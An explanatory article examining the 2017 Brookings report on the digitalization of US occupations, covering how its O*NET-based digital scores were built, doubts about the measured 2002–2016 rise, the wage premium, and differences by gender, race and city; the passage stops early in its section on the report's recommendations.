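# Digitalization and the American Workforce: the 2017 Brookings report on how digital US jobs had become

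## What was the report, and how did it score how digital a job is?

*Digitalization and the American workforce* (2017) is a study of how much American jobs involved computers by the mid-2010s. Mark Muro, Sifan Liu, Jacob Whiton and Siddharth Kulkarni wrote it at the Metropolitan Policy Program of the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, with funding from Microsoft and Bank of America, among others. They gave each of 545 occupations a digital score from 0 to 100 for 2002 and another for 2016. They based nearly all their findings, which cover pay, job growth, gender, race and metropolitan areas, on these scores.

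*Digitalization and the American Workforce* defines digitalization as the spread of digital technology into businesses and workplaces. Earlier researchers had mostly measured it by how much industries invested in computers or how many IT-trained workers a region had. Muro and colleagues thought these measures were too coarse to show what happens in particular jobs. The insurance industry's spending on computers, for instance, doesn't show whether the claims adjuster or the receptionist uses them. The most ambitious earlier attempt they knew of, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital America* (2015), rated whole industries and had no regional data. Muro's team wanted a score for each occupation, which they could then use to rate any industry or city with a known mix of jobs.

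*Digitalization and the American Workforce* uses three sets of government data. The scores come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation requires. Job counts and wages come from Occupational Employment Statistics (OES), a survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the breakdowns by gender and race come from the Current Population Survey.

### Two questions about computers

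O*NET holds ratings of the knowledge, skills, tools, training and daily activities that go with hundreds of occupations. Muro and colleagues chose two of its three technology variables. The first, knowledge of computers and electronics, covers hardware, software and programming. The second, interacting with computers, is a work activity that includes everything from entering data to writing software.

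This is a broad definition of "digital", and other researchers have used narrower ones. In *Race Alongside the Machines*, Abuallail and Vu (2022) scored Canadian occupations on six O*NET items: the two Brookings used, plus programming, telecommunications, engineering design, and engineering and technology. They combined the six with a harmonic mean, an average that one low value pulls down sharply, so a job has to rate well on all six to rank near the top. An office job that involves working in spreadsheets all day but no programming would score much lower on their measure than on the Brookings one.

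For each item, a rater scores how important the knowledge or activity is to the job, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and what level of it the job needs, on a scale from 0 to 7 in the database. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a much higher level of it because they argue cases before judges and juries.

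The raters are usually people who do the job, though trained analysts did much of the early rating, which matters for the 2002 scores. The questionnaires attach sample tasks, called anchors, to points on the level scale to show raters what the levels mean. In the 2005 version of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupation Expert Method Questionnaires*, the lowest anchor for knowledge of computers and electronics is "Operate a VCR to watch a pre-recorded training tape". The middle one is "Use a word processor" and the highest is "Create a program to scan computer disks for viruses". For the work activity, the three anchors are entering employee details into a database, writing software to keep track of parts in inventory, and setting up a new computer system for a large multinational.

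The reference to a VCR shows how old the scale is. The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* later set out new anchors for both kinds of item, but the scores in the 2017 report predate them. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), part of a review of the whole database, reports that early test respondents found some anchors unfamiliar or distracting and struggled with the rating task. The same review calls the phrase "needed to perform the job" ambiguous, since performing a job barely and performing it very well can take different abilities. Handel (2016), in *The O*NET content model*, likewise found many items vague and overcomplicated, but he also found that they correlate noticeably with wages, so they are not pure noise. The ratings seem reliable enough to separate a programmer from a roofer, but small gaps between similar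 occupations should be treated with caution.

### From four ratings to one score

The score uses four ratings per occupation, a level rating and an importance rating for both the knowledge item and the activity item. The report's conditions for its tiers involve all four, and *The Future of the US Digital Economy*, a 2024 Brookings follow-up by Maxim, Muro and colleagues, describes the score the same way. One sentence of the 2017 report could be read as describing only two ratings, level for knowledge and importance for activity.

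A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is not the same thing as a 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, so the ratings need a common footing first. O*NET's own formula does this:

standardized score = (rating − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100

An importance of 3 becomes (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) × 100, or 50. A level of 5 becomes 5 ÷ 7 × 100, or 71.4.

It is less certain how the report turned the standardized ratings into one number. Muro and colleagues write that they gave the scores equal weight and took a "weighted sum of the two variables", which could describe more than one equation. Their cut-offs help narrow down the options. They meant the high tier to require at least level 5 and importance 3 on both items, and the medium tier at least level 3 and importance 2. The table shows how a job exactly on each boundary would score under two possible rules, a plain average and a geometric mean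 (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together).

| | Level 5, importance 3 | Level 3, importance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized ratings | 71.4 and 50 | 42.9 and 25 |
| Plain average | 60.7 | 33.9 |
| Geometric mean | 59.8 | 32.7 |
| Published cut-off | 60 | 33 |

The geometric mean of level and importance rounds exactly to the published cut-offs, and the average comes close, at 61 and 34. The report may have taken the geometric mean within each item and then averaged the two items, which would fit both the cut-offs and the phrase "weighted sum". This is a reconstruction, so the exact equation remains uncertain. The choice matters only for jobs where level and importance are far apart. For example, standardized ratings of 80 and 20 have an average of 50 but a geometric mean of 40.

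The report is also slightly inconsistent about the bottom of the scale. It gives the combined score a range of 1 to 100, but the standardization formula starts at 0, and the tables in Muro and colleagues' second appendix list many occupations with a score of 0 in 2002, including carpenters, roofers and taxi drivers.

### Low, medium and high

Occupations scoring below 33 are classed as low digital, those from 33 to 60 as medium, and those above 60 as high. Muro and colleagues chose these cut-offs over a mean or median because they correspond to points on the original rating scales.

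The correspondence is loose because, in a single combined score, a high rating for importance can make up for a low rating for level, and vice versa. Suppose computers are extremely important to a job (5 out of 5) but the job needs only level 3 on both items. The standardized ratings are 100 for importance and 42.9 for level, so the job scores 71 by the plain average or 65 by the geometric mean. Either score makes the job "high digital", even though it is two levels short of the stated condition. The top tier can therefore include people who use ordinary software all day as well as people who build it. In the 2016 scores, it includes travel agents (64) and medical secretaries (63) along with programmers.

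Application software developers score 94, near the top of the scale, while financial managers score 61, just inside the high tier. Registered nurses score 55, security guards 31 and construction laborers 17. The score does not rank jobs by skill, schooling or prestige, since auto mechanics and general office clerks score the same as nurses, and family doctors tie with retail salespeople at 46.

The score also misses some of the ways technology reshapes a job. It measures what jobs require of workers, which is narrower than the report's definition of digitalization. Muro and colleagues name Uber drivers among the workers who spend sizable parts of the day on digital tools, yet taxi drivers and chauffeurs score 16. An app that finds the passenger and plans the route can transform the work without requiring the driver to know much about computers.

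The 2017 report is inconsistent about whether a score of 60 is medium or high. The text counts only scores *above* 60 as high and gives sales managers, at 60, as an example of a medium job, but the table of tiers on the next page puts the high tier at "60 and above". *As the digitalization of work expands, place-based solutions can bridge the gaps*, which Brookings published in 2023, counts 60 as high. The difference matters because 25 of the 545 occupations have a rounded 2016 score of exactly 60, including secondary school teachers, receptionists and construction managers.

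A change of a few points in an occupation's score can move many workers between tiers. Maxim and colleagues report that general and operations managers, a very large occupation, fell from 61 to 57 in a single O*NET release and so dropped out of the high tier, while chief executives rose from 49 to 65 and entered it. Holding the 2023 workforce fixed, they also found that the high tier contained over 13 million computer, engineering and management jobs with 2023 scores, but 9.3 million with 2019 scores. Shares of "high digital" employment are therefore less certain than the scores themselves.

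### How 964 occupations became 545

O*NET divides work into more occupations than the employment statistics do. To match the scores with job counts and wages, Muro and colleagues converted O*NET's 964 occupations to the government's Standard Occupational Classification, which left 774 occupations. Where several O*NET occupations fell under one heading, they averaged the scores.

The larger cut came from the need for two ratings of each occupation. O*NET's staff update the database in batches, so many occupations have no rating for a given year. The authors kept only occupations with a first survey between 2002 and 2004 and at least one update from 2009 on. They used the earliest rating for 2002 and the latest for 2016. This removed another 229 occupations. The remaining 545 held 90.8 percent of US employment in May 2016, so coverage of the workforce is good even though close to a third of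 the occupations are missing.

Under this rule, the 2016 scores for some jobs may rest on ratings from 2009. The authors call this arrangement conservative because, if jobs grow steadily more digital, a 2009 rating understates the 2016 score and a 2004 rating overstates the 2002 score. The true rise would then be larger than the measured one. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes the trend that the scores are meant to measure.

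The government revised the occupational classification in 2010 and split some of the older occupations, so the authors used employment shares as weights to link the two versions. These shares are listed as 2016 figures in the main report but as 2010 figures in the methodology appendix, a discrepancy that probably has little effect on the results. Because the OES survey had changed its methods and categories, the authors were also wary of comparing its job statistics over time and did not report changes in employment or pay for individual occupations.

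Maxim and colleagues had no score for 1.5 million software developers in their 2023 data because of the same kind of reclassification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had merged two software developer occupations into one in 2018, and the new occupation still needed its own O*NET survey.

### Industries and places

The score for an industry, state or metropolitan area is the average of the national scores of its occupations, weighted by each occupation's share of its jobs in the OES data.

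In a hypothetical town where 60 percent of workers are construction laborers (who score 17) and 40 percent are registered nurses (55), the average score is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 55, or 32.2. If the shares swap, the average rises to 39.8, even though neither occupation's score has changed. Industry scores are also weighted averages. Professional, scientific and technical services averaged 55 for 2016, and accommodation and food services 30, because the first employs many people in high-scoring occupations and the second employs many cooks and waiters.

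A nurse therefore scores 55 whether they work in a research hospital in Boston or a small rural clinic. Muro and colleagues acknowledge this as a key shortcoming. They could not rate the same job differently by city or employer because O*NET's public data are averages for whole occupations, not individual workers' answers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) says the estimates are intended to distinguish between occupations, not necessarily to capture subtler differences between jobs in different industries.

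The report gives every worker in an occupation the same score, so two cities' scores differ only because their mixes of occupations differ. If nurses in Boston use more advanced systems than nurses elsewhere, the metropolitan scores don't reflect it. The comparisons by gender and race also leave out any differences between workers in the same occupation.

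## How fast did jobs become more digital, and can the measured rise be trusted?

Between 2002 and 2016, the share of US employment in high-digital occupations rose from 4.8 to 23 percent. The share in medium-digital occupations rose from 39.5 to 47.5 percent, while the share in low-digital occupations fell from 55.7 to 29.5 percent. Muro and colleagues, who call the pace "extremely rapid", found that digital scores rose in 517 of the 545 occupations and that the average score rose from 29 to 46.

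Every industry group in their data gained as well. Construction gained most, from 12 to 33, and agriculture least, from 7 to 16.

Other evidence supports the direction of this change, but probably not its size. Many, perhaps all, of the 2002 scores came from a different kind of rater than the 2016 scores. A study that avoids this problem found a rise about half as fast.

### Which average?

In the main text, Muro and colleagues report that the national average score rose from 29 to 46, but in an endnote they give the rise as 25.9 to 40.8. Neither pair matches the simple average of the 545 scores in their appendix, which rose from about 27 to 50.

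The endnote's figures, like the industry scores, are weighted by employment. The weighting lowers the 2016 average because many large occupations, such as janitors and food preparation workers, have low scores.

Weighting doesn't fully explain the gap between the two published averages, because the 29 seems to be weighted too. The low, medium and high tiers averaged 14.1, 43.3 and 78.6 in 2002, and weighting these by each tier's share of employment gives 28.7. The endnote's averages are about 11 percent lower than the text's in both years. For the endnote, the authors may have divided by all US jobs, including the roughly 9 percent with no score, which in effect counts those jobs as zeros. That would explain most of the gap, but it is a guess.

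### Change within occupations

A national average can rise because the work in each occupation becomes more digital, or because employment shifts toward occupations that were already digital. Economists separate these effects with a shift-share decomposition.

In an imaginary town, 40 percent of workers are registered nurses and 60 percent are construction laborers. By 2016 the split is half and half, the nurses' score has risen from 38 to 55, and the laborers' score has risen from 2 to 17. The town's average has risen by 19.6 points, from 16.4 to 36. If the split had not changed, the average would have risen by 15.8 points, which is the change within occupations. If the scores had not changed, the shift from laboring to nursing would have added 3.6 points. The remaining 0.2 points arise because nursing, the growing occupation, also had the slightly larger rise in score.

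Muro and colleagues attribute 14.6 points of the 14.9-point national increase to rising scores within occupations. That is 98 percent, but they give the share as roughly 96 percent in the same endnote.

Other research supports this part of the result. In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) ran the same kind of decomposition on 244 O*NET questions about work for 2005 to 2015, and found that change within occupations outweighed shifts between them for 222. One reason is that the mix of occupations changes slowly. The correlation between occupations' employment in 2005 and in 2015 was 0.983.

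But a decomposition doesn't separate real changes in a job from changes in how people rated it. If the 2002 scores were too low, nearly all of that error ends up in the within-occupation part.

### Who did the rating in 2002?

According to O*NET, its database held only ratings by occupational analysts up to version 4.0, released in June 2002, although Muro and colleagues describe it as a survey of people who do the job. The analysts refined data from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government reference work whose last edition appeared in 1991, and extrapolated from these data to the new O*NET scales. O*NET strongly encourages researchers who study change over time to start from version 5.0.

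O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0* helps estimate how many of the 2002 scores could have come from workers. Version 5.0, in April 2003, included the first newly collected ratings, for 54 occupations. Version 6.0 added 126 and version 7.0 another 100, for a total of 280. The list has no date for version 7.0, but O*NET planned two updates a year, which would put it around the end of 2004.

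At least 265 of the 545 occupations, nearly half, must therefore have started from an analyst rating. This count is approximate because O*NET's occupations don't match the report's one to one. But even if versions 8.0 and 9.0 had arrived in time, the total would be only 480.

The real number of analyst ratings is probably higher, possibly all 545. Muro and colleagues used the earliest score from 2002 on, and O*NET 4.0 already had analyst ratings for all of its more than 900 occupations. They also describe the database structure O*NET has used since 2002 in terms that closely match O*NET's own description of version 4.0.

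For the affected occupations, the measured rise is the difference between an analyst's estimate from older data and workers' answers years later. According to the National Research Council's *Uses in Research* (2010), it is an open question whether analysts or workers rate jobs more accurately. Even if both give reasonable ratings, they may use the scale differently, so a job's score could change even though the job hasn't.

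The appendix has some signs that analysts, rather than workers, rated some occupations in 2002. That year, 33 occupations scored exactly 0, including plumbers, dishwashers and crane operators. None did in 2016. O*NET usually averages answers from 20 to 40 workers per occupation, so a score of 0 would require nearly all of them to call computers unimportant. An analyst could produce a 0 much more easily. Ten kinds of college teacher, from historians to agricultural scientists, also all scored 36 in 2002, but ranged from 56 to 69 in 2016. The analysts seem to have given the whole group one rating in 2002.

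The largest jumps are harder to interpret because some of these jobs did change a lot. One outside check is an October 2003 household survey that asked people whether they used a computer at their main job. The table lists some of the jumps alongside rates of computer use from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons who used a computer or the Internet at work*, which are for broad groups of occupations, not individual jobs.

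| Occupation | Score, 2002 | Score, 2016 | Computer use in the wider group, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 0 | 56 | 11.0% (farming, fishing and forestry) |
| Photographers | 17 | 70 | 78.7% (professional) |
| Tool and die makers | 3 | 51 | 29.6% (production) |
| Chefs and head cooks | 3 | 46 | 27.5% (service) |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | 8 | 50 | 41.9% (installation and repair) |
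| Carpenters | 0 | 24 | 18.9% (construction and extraction) |

The photographers' jump is believable because they went from film to digital cameras in these years. The chefs' jump is less believable because it puts them level with family doctors. Heating and cooling mechanics scored 8 in 2002, in a group where about four in ten people already used a computer at work, which suggests that the score was too low. None of this is proof, because an occupation can differ from its group, and someone can use a computer every day without needing to know much about it.

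The industry figures have the same problem. Construction had the largest gain of any industry, but many of its trades started at or near 0.

### Did the least digital jobs change most?

Muro and colleagues write that the increases in digital scores were largest in the middle and toward the lower end of the skills distribution. They grouped occupations by 2002 tier and followed each group to 2016. The low tier's average score rose from 14 to 36 and the medium tier's from 43 to 55, while the high tier's fell from 79 to 77.

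Part of this pattern would appear even if no job had changed, because of regression to the mean. Suppose every occupation's true score is 30, but rating errors put half at 20 and half at 40. Rating the low and high groups again, with new errors, would give both an average of about 30. The low group would seem to have gained about 10 points and the high group to have lost about 10, only because the first ratings determined the groups.

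The scores certainly contained some noise. Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers fell from 60 to 35 and sheet metal workers from 44 to 27, and it's hard to see why either job would have needed so much less computer knowledge. The scale also limited some changes, since an occupation at 0 couldn't fall and software developers, at 97, had almost no room to rise.

Regression to the mean can't explain the rise in the overall average, because the errors that raise some scores and lower others cancel out in the average. But it weakens the claim that the least digital jobs changed most, especially if the analysts also rated those jobs too low.

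The main text also has some errors. Muro and colleagues write that the score for computer network support specialists rose from 61 to 74, but their appendix gives those scores for people who program computer-controlled machine tools and shows network specialists rising from 81 to 93. They also write that 229 low-digital occupations, or 48 percent, moved up a tier. The 48 percent is right for workers (33 million out of 69 million), but about 335 occupations started in the low tier, so the share of occupations should be around 68 percent. These errors don't affect the averages, but the appendix is the better source for individual scores.

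### The 23 percent depends on the cut-off

The rise in high-digital employment from 4.8 to 23 percent is the least robust of the headline results, because so many occupations were close to the cutoff score of 60 in 2016. That year, 86 of the 545 occupations scored from 58 to 62, compared with 14 in 2002.

Thirty of the 86 occupations scored 61 or 62, just inside the high tier. They include some very large ones, such as customer service representatives (up from 25 to 61), general and operations managers (50 to 61) and secretaries (55 to 62). None of the thirty would count as high digital if they had scored two points lower. General and operations managers did later drop out of the high tier. A cut-off two or three points lower would add elementary school teachers and lawyers, both at 58.

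The average score is a better guide to the trend than the share of high-digital jobs because it is more stable. An error of two points in every occupation would move the average by only two points.

### How large was the real rise?

Freeman and colleagues avoided the change of raters by using only workers' own ratings. They had suitable data for 371 occupations, which covered about 60 percent of US employment. Because O*NET updates its ratings in batches, they took ratings from 2003 to 2008 and from 2013 to 2018, then adjusted the two sets to represent 2005 and 2015.

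The average importance of computer and electronics knowledge rose from 2.53 to 2.77 on the scale from 1 to 5. This was the largest increase among the four areas of knowledge listed, and nearly all of it came from change within occupations. On the standardized scale, the average rose from 38 to 44, or 6 points in ten years. At that pace, it would rise about 8 points in 14 years, roughly half the rise of 15 to 17 points in the Brookings report.

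The comparison is imperfect because it uses only the importance rating, for only one of the two items in the digital score, and because the occupations that Freeman and colleagues had to leave out may have changed faster. Using importance alone probably matters little, since Freeman and colleagues got similar results with the level ratings and the National Research Council considers the two scales largely redundant.

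The two studies' starting points are much further apart than their end points. Freeman and colleagues' average of 44 for 2015 is close to the Brookings averages of 41 and 46 for 2016. But their average for 2005 is 38, while the Brookings averages for 2002 are 26 and 29. If both were right, computer demands would have risen by 9 to 12 points in three years and then by only 6 in the next ten.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) shows no such jump. The share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 53.3 percent in September 2001 to 55.5 percent in October 2003, or about one point a year. More likely, the 2002 scores were too low.

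The 4.8 percent figure for high-digital jobs in 2002 may also be too low. In the same survey, about 36 percent of all workers in 2003 used spreadsheets or databases on the job, and about 9 percent said they did programming. Not all of them would have been in high-digital occupations, since the tiers depend on an occupation's average, but the gap is large.

Muro and colleagues are right that outdated "2016" scores make the measured rise too small, but only slightly. If scores rise 0.6 points a year, one from 2009 would be about 4 points too low for 2016, and most scores would be more recent. The "2002" scores have the opposite effect, because the analysts worked from older data and some of the measured rise may have happened in the 1990s.

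The evidence supports a broad rise in the computer demands of existing jobs, at perhaps half the reported speed, but not the nearly fivefold growth in high-digital employment or the especially large gains among the least digital jobs. Comparisons between occupations in 2016 are more reliable than comparisons with 2002, because the 2016 scores don't depend on the analysts' early ratings.

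## Who gained from digital jobs, and where?

In 2016, workers in high-digital occupations earned $72,896 a year on average, compared with $48,274 in medium-digital occupations and $30,393 in low-digital ones. (Another table in the report gives the top figure as $70,896, probably a typo.) Much of this gap reflects education, since software developers usually have degrees, unlike most cooks. Muro and colleagues therefore compared occupations that need the same education and found that the more digital ones still paid more, though it is much less certain that digital skills were the reason.

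### The wage premium

The comparison is a regression, which here finds the equation that best predicts each occupation's average wage from its education level and digital score:

average wage = base + amount for education + (premium × digital score)

Muro and colleagues sorted occupations into four education groups, using the requirement that workers in each occupation most often reported. In the 2016 equation, the base is $29,224 for jobs that need a high school diploma or less. Some college adds $8,515 to that base, a bachelor's degree $30,370 and an advanced degree $55,147. Each point of digital score adds $293.

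Suppose two occupations both require a bachelor's degree but have digital scores of 60 and 40. The equation predicts average wages of about $77,160 and $71,300, a difference of $5,856. In 2002, each additional point was associated with only $166 more in wages (in 2016 dollars), or $3,324 for the same 20-point gap.

Education matters far more than the digital score in this equation. A bachelor's degree goes with as much extra pay as 104 digital points, more than the whole scale. Even a 50-point gap between two occupations would go with a pay difference of $14,640, about a third of the difference between the high and low tiers.

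Education and digital score together account for 44 percent of the variation in wages across occupations, so many occupations' wages are far from what those two factors would predict. Registered nurses and auto mechanics both have a digital score of 55 and fall under "some college", but nurses averaged $72,180 and mechanics $41,400. General office clerks and construction laborers need no more than a secondary education, but clerks, who score 55, earned $33,010, while laborers, who score 17, earned $37,890.

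The premium compares different occupations in the same year, so it also doesn't show that pay rises when a job becomes more digital. Axios' *People in highly digitized jobs earn more, report finds* makes that claim in its opening line, "The more your job is digitizing, the more you are earning". Jobs that started in the low tier went from an average score of 14 to 36. For a job that made this change and needs only a secondary diploma, the two equations predict pay of $39,936 in 2002 and $39,764 in 2016, both in 2016 dollars. Predicted pay barely changed because the base fell while the premium rose.

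The near-doubling of the premium is also uncertain, because some of it may come from the switch from analysts to workers as raters. Occupations in the 2002 low tier scored an average of 64.5 points lower than those in the high tier in 2002, but only 40.7 points lower in 2016. If the pay gap between the two groups had stayed the same, this narrowing alone would have raised pay per point by 58 percent. Some of the narrowing probably comes from the change of raters.

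### Do pencils raise wages?

Economists had argued about this kind of premium for two decades before the Brookings report. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) used three large German surveys and found that, as in the United States, people who used computers at work earned much more than people who didn't. But it also found large wage premiums for people who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who sat down while working.

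Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers are unlikely to pay extra for that skill. More likely, people in well-paid jobs happen to use pencils, and the same could be true of computers.

*Computers and the Wage Structure* raises another doubt. In US data from 1984 to 1993, the estimated wage premium for using a computer was about as large as the premium for two years of schooling. If the whole computer premium were a return to skill, learning to use a computer at work would take the average user the equivalent of two years of school, which seems unlikely.

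*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2007) repeated the pencil test on the later 1998/99 wave of the German survey. Computer users earned about 31 percent more than non-users. The gap shrank to 20 percent after controls for schooling, experience and other personal characteristics, to 13 percent after adding controls for the tasks people did, and to about 8 percent after adding employer and occupation. Pencil users earned about 6 percent more before controls, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero after controls for personal characteristics and tasks.

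The pencil objection doesn't hold for every period. Spitz-Oener's explanation, which the paper calls speculative, is that pencil users and computer users did similar work in 1979 but different work by the late 1990s. Computer users had moved toward analysis and dealing with people, which paid well, while pencil users were increasingly mechanics, masons and nurses. Even then, a test of all the tools together still found a wage premium for people who sat down at work.

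A newer approach tests people's skills instead of asking what tools they use. In *Returns to ICT Skills*, Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold (2020) used test results from 19 countries. To separate the effect of digital skills from that of general ability, they relied on skill differences caused by technical differences in broadband access. They found that raising skills from the level of an average country to that of a top one increased earnings by about 8 percent. Part of the gain came from people moving into occupations with more abstract work.

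Digital skills therefore probably raise pay, but the $293 isn't a good estimate of how much. The Brookings regression controls only for education, while more than 70 percent of the German computer premium disappeared with fuller controls. The regression also compares whole occupations, so it can't show whether a nurse who is good with computers earns more than one who isn't. Nurses may earn more than mechanics because of licensing, responsibility or a shortage of nurses, none of which the regression controls for.

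### Job growth at both ends

The economy added about 13 million jobs from 2010 to 2016. Muro and colleagues count 4.9 million of them as low digital, 4.2 million as medium and 3.9 million as high. If they sorted these jobs by 2016 score, employment grew by about 14 percent in the low tier, 7 percent in the medium tier and 14 percent in the high tier. This is the "U-shaped" pattern in the report, with faster growth at both ends than in the middle.

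Computer and business occupations grew quickly, as did personal care and food preparation, while office and education jobs grew slowly. The pattern is loose, though, since the curve that Muro and colleagues fitted to 21 broad occupation groups accounts for only about 36 percent of the variation in growth.

About 62 percent of the new jobs were medium or high digital, though these tiers held about 70 percent of all jobs in 2016. High-digital jobs had more than their share of the growth, but medium-digital jobs had much less. These figures don't fit well with the report's statement that job creation "heavily favored digitally oriented occupations".

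Muro and colleagues explain the U shape using the work of the economist David Autor. Computers are good at routine tasks that follow explicit rules, such as filing and bookkeeping, so they replace many workers in the middle of the pay scale. Computers also make analysts and managers more productive, which raises demand for those workers. Cleaning and personal care are hard to automate, and well-paid workers spend more on such services as their incomes grow. Some people who lose middle-paid jobs also move into service work, which holds down wages there.

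From 2010 to 2016, average wages after inflation rose a little over 0.8 percent a year in high-digital occupations and 0.3 percent in medium ones, and fell about 0.2 percent in low ones. The fall came mainly from personal care, a very large group, since most other low-digital groups had small gains.

But the report doesn't test Autor's explanation, because the digital score doesn't measure how routine a job is. Nurses and general office clerks both score 55, but a clerk's work is much easier to reduce to rules. Muro and colleagues treat health care as an exception to the slow growth in the middle. The period also starts just after a deep recession, so some of the growth was probably recovery.

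"Digitalization and the American Workforce" also describes industries' digital scores as strongly associated with wage growth, but across the 23 industry groups in its own table, the correlation is close to zero. It rises to about 0.4 without agriculture, which had the lowest score and some of the fastest wage growth.

### Gender and race

The table shows the average digital score that Muro and colleagues found for the jobs held by each group.

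| Group | 2002 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 32 | 48 |
| Men | 26 | 45 |
| Asian workers | 33 | 51 |
| White workers | 30 | 48 |
| Black workers | 27 | 44 |
| Hispanic workers | 22 | 40 |

Women's jobs had a higher average digital score than men's, even though women held only 25.5 percent of computer and mathematical jobs and 14.2 percent of engineering jobs. This is because men held most jobs at both the top and the bottom of the scale. Women made up about 72 percent of office and administrative workers and 76 percent of health care practitioners, whose jobs mostly scored in the middle or higher, but only 3 percent of construction workers.

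American women had an average digital score three points higher than men's, but they earned less on average. Going by the wage regression, a three-point lead should be worth about $880 a year.

The gaps by race barely changed. Hispanic workers' jobs scored an average of 8 points lower than white workers' jobs in both years, and the gap between Black and white workers' jobs grew from 3 points to 4. Hispanic workers held about 17 percent of all jobs, but 34 percent of construction jobs and 7 percent of computer and mathematical jobs. Asian workers held 6 percent of all jobs and 21 percent of computer and mathematical jobs.

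These scores describe jobs, not people's abilities. The report also includes results from an international survey that tested how well adults solved problems using digital tools. In 2012–2014, 33 percent of Black adults in the US scored below the lowest proficiency level, compared with 25 percent of Hispanic adults and 10 percent of white adults. Yet Black workers held jobs with higher digital scores than Hispanic workers did. The test covers all adults, not only workers, but the reversal shows that job scores are a poor measure of skill.

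Muro and colleagues write that the differences in job scores "almost certainly contribute" to unequal access to opportunity. The causation could also run the other way. If hiring or schooling keeps a group out of office and technical jobs, its average score will be low.

### "Good jobs" without a degree

The report defines "good jobs" as full-time jobs that pay more than the national average wage but don't require a bachelor's degree, and it counts about 14 million of them in 89 occupations. The share of these jobs that needed medium or high digital skill rose from 49 percent in 2002 to 87 percent in 2016, and their average digital score rose from 29 to 50.

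The 49 percent is probably too low, as are the 2002 scores it is based on. The 87 percent is more reliable and has some outside support. Burning Glass, a firm that analyzes job advertisements, found that employers asked for basic office software skills, such as spreadsheets and word processing, in 78 percent of online postings for middle-skill jobs.

Among these jobs, the medium-digital ones paid the most, averaging $65,342, compared with $62,368 for the high-digital ones and $53,237 for the low-digital ones. Most of these jobs seem to require basic computer skills, but these figures give no sign that advanced skills paid more.

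### Cities: closer together or further apart?

Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, average digital scores in 2016 ranged from 47 in San Jose to 36 in Las Vegas and Bakersfield. Boston was second, at 44. Most of the others were between 39 and 43, so small differences in rank mean little.

The state scores in Muro and colleagues' appendix match the metropolitan scores for 2002 but not for 2016. California averages 46 in 2016, though every metropolitan area in the state except San Jose scores 43 or less. Nevada averages 41, though Las Vegas scores 36 and Reno 38. The state scores seem to be on the same basis as the lower national average (26) in 2002 but the higher one (46) in 2016, so the reported state increases of 18 to 22 points are probably too large.

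Muro and colleagues found that metropolitan areas with low scores in 2002 tended to gain more by 2016, and concluded that average scores were converging. Salt Lake City gained 18 points and Washington only 12, but the tendency was weak. San Jose and Las Vegas, for example, were 11 points apart in both years.

The share of workers in high-digital jobs followed the opposite pattern, growing most where it was already high. San Jose, Washington and Austin all had shares above 10 percent in 2002 and gained more than 20 percentage points. Stockton, Youngstown and McAllen started below 2 percent and gained around 10 points. By 2016 the share was nearly 38 percent in San Jose and 14.6 percent in Stockton.

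Both patterns can come from the same national rise in scores, even if nobody changes jobs. Imagine two towns where everyone is either a secretary or a heavy truck driver. Nationally, secretaries' score rose from 55 to 62 and truck drivers' from 7 to 30.

| | Town A: 70% secretaries, 30% drivers | Town B: 30% secretaries, 70% drivers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 2002 | 40.6 | 21.4 | 19.2 |
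| Average score, 2016 | 52.4 | 39.6 | 12.8 |
| High-digital share, 2002 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| High-digital share, 2016 | 70% | 30% | 40 |

The average scores converge because truck drivers gained more points than secretaries, but the high-digital shares diverge because only the secretaries crossed the threshold of 60. Several other large office occupations also crossed it, including accountants (48 to 63) and office supervisors (39 to 64). Cities with many offices would therefore have pulled ahead in high-digital share even if they had added no software jobs.

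Technology jobs may well have clustered in places like San Jose too, but the report doesn't separate the effect of the cut-off from real changes in the local mix of jobs. The divergence also depends on the measure used. The gap between San Jose's share and Stockton's widened in percentage points, but the ratio between them shrank because Stockton's share grew more than sevenfold while San Jose's grew less than fourfold.

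### Digital cities or educated cities?

Metropolitan areas where jobs were more digital also had higher wages. Average pay was $64,000 or more in San Jose, San Francisco and Washington, and $45,000 or less in Las Vegas, Bakersfield and Riverside. Muro and colleagues suggest that differences in digital skills may be helping to widen the economic gaps between cities.

Endnote 54 considerably weakens the finding that more digital metropolitan areas pay more. Once the regression included the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, the digital score no longer predicted wages. Its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, was −0.05. Researchers usually look for a value of at least about 2 in either direction. *Digitalization and the American Workforce* calls digital scores "a leading expression of educational attainment" in this context. Muro and Liu's *The digitalisation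 of everything* (LSE Business Review, 2017) repeats the finding without this caveat.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of technology on local wages. Digital scores and education are so closely linked across cities that their effects can be hard to separate in a regression, and national scores don't capture any differences in how local employers use computers. Muro and colleagues also cite a study by Beaudry, Doms and Lewis that measured the adoption of personal computers directly and found that relative wages rose fastest in the cities that adopted them earliest and most quickly.

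## What did the report advise, and how does it compare with later studies of AI and jobs?

Muro and colleagues ended their 2017 report with three recommendations: train more IT specialists, teach everyday office software to nearly everyone, and cultivate human qualities that computers lack. They also thought digital skills gave workers some protection from automation, which was reasonable given the technology of 2017. But later Brookings studies found that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, could do much of the work in highly digital jobs.

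### The three recommendations

Muro and colleagues wanted employers to get more IT specialists by retraining the people they already had. A help-desk worker, for example, could move into software development or cybersecurity. They also favored apprenticeships, industry certificates, coding boot camps, more computer science in schools, and more effort to bring in women and people of color.

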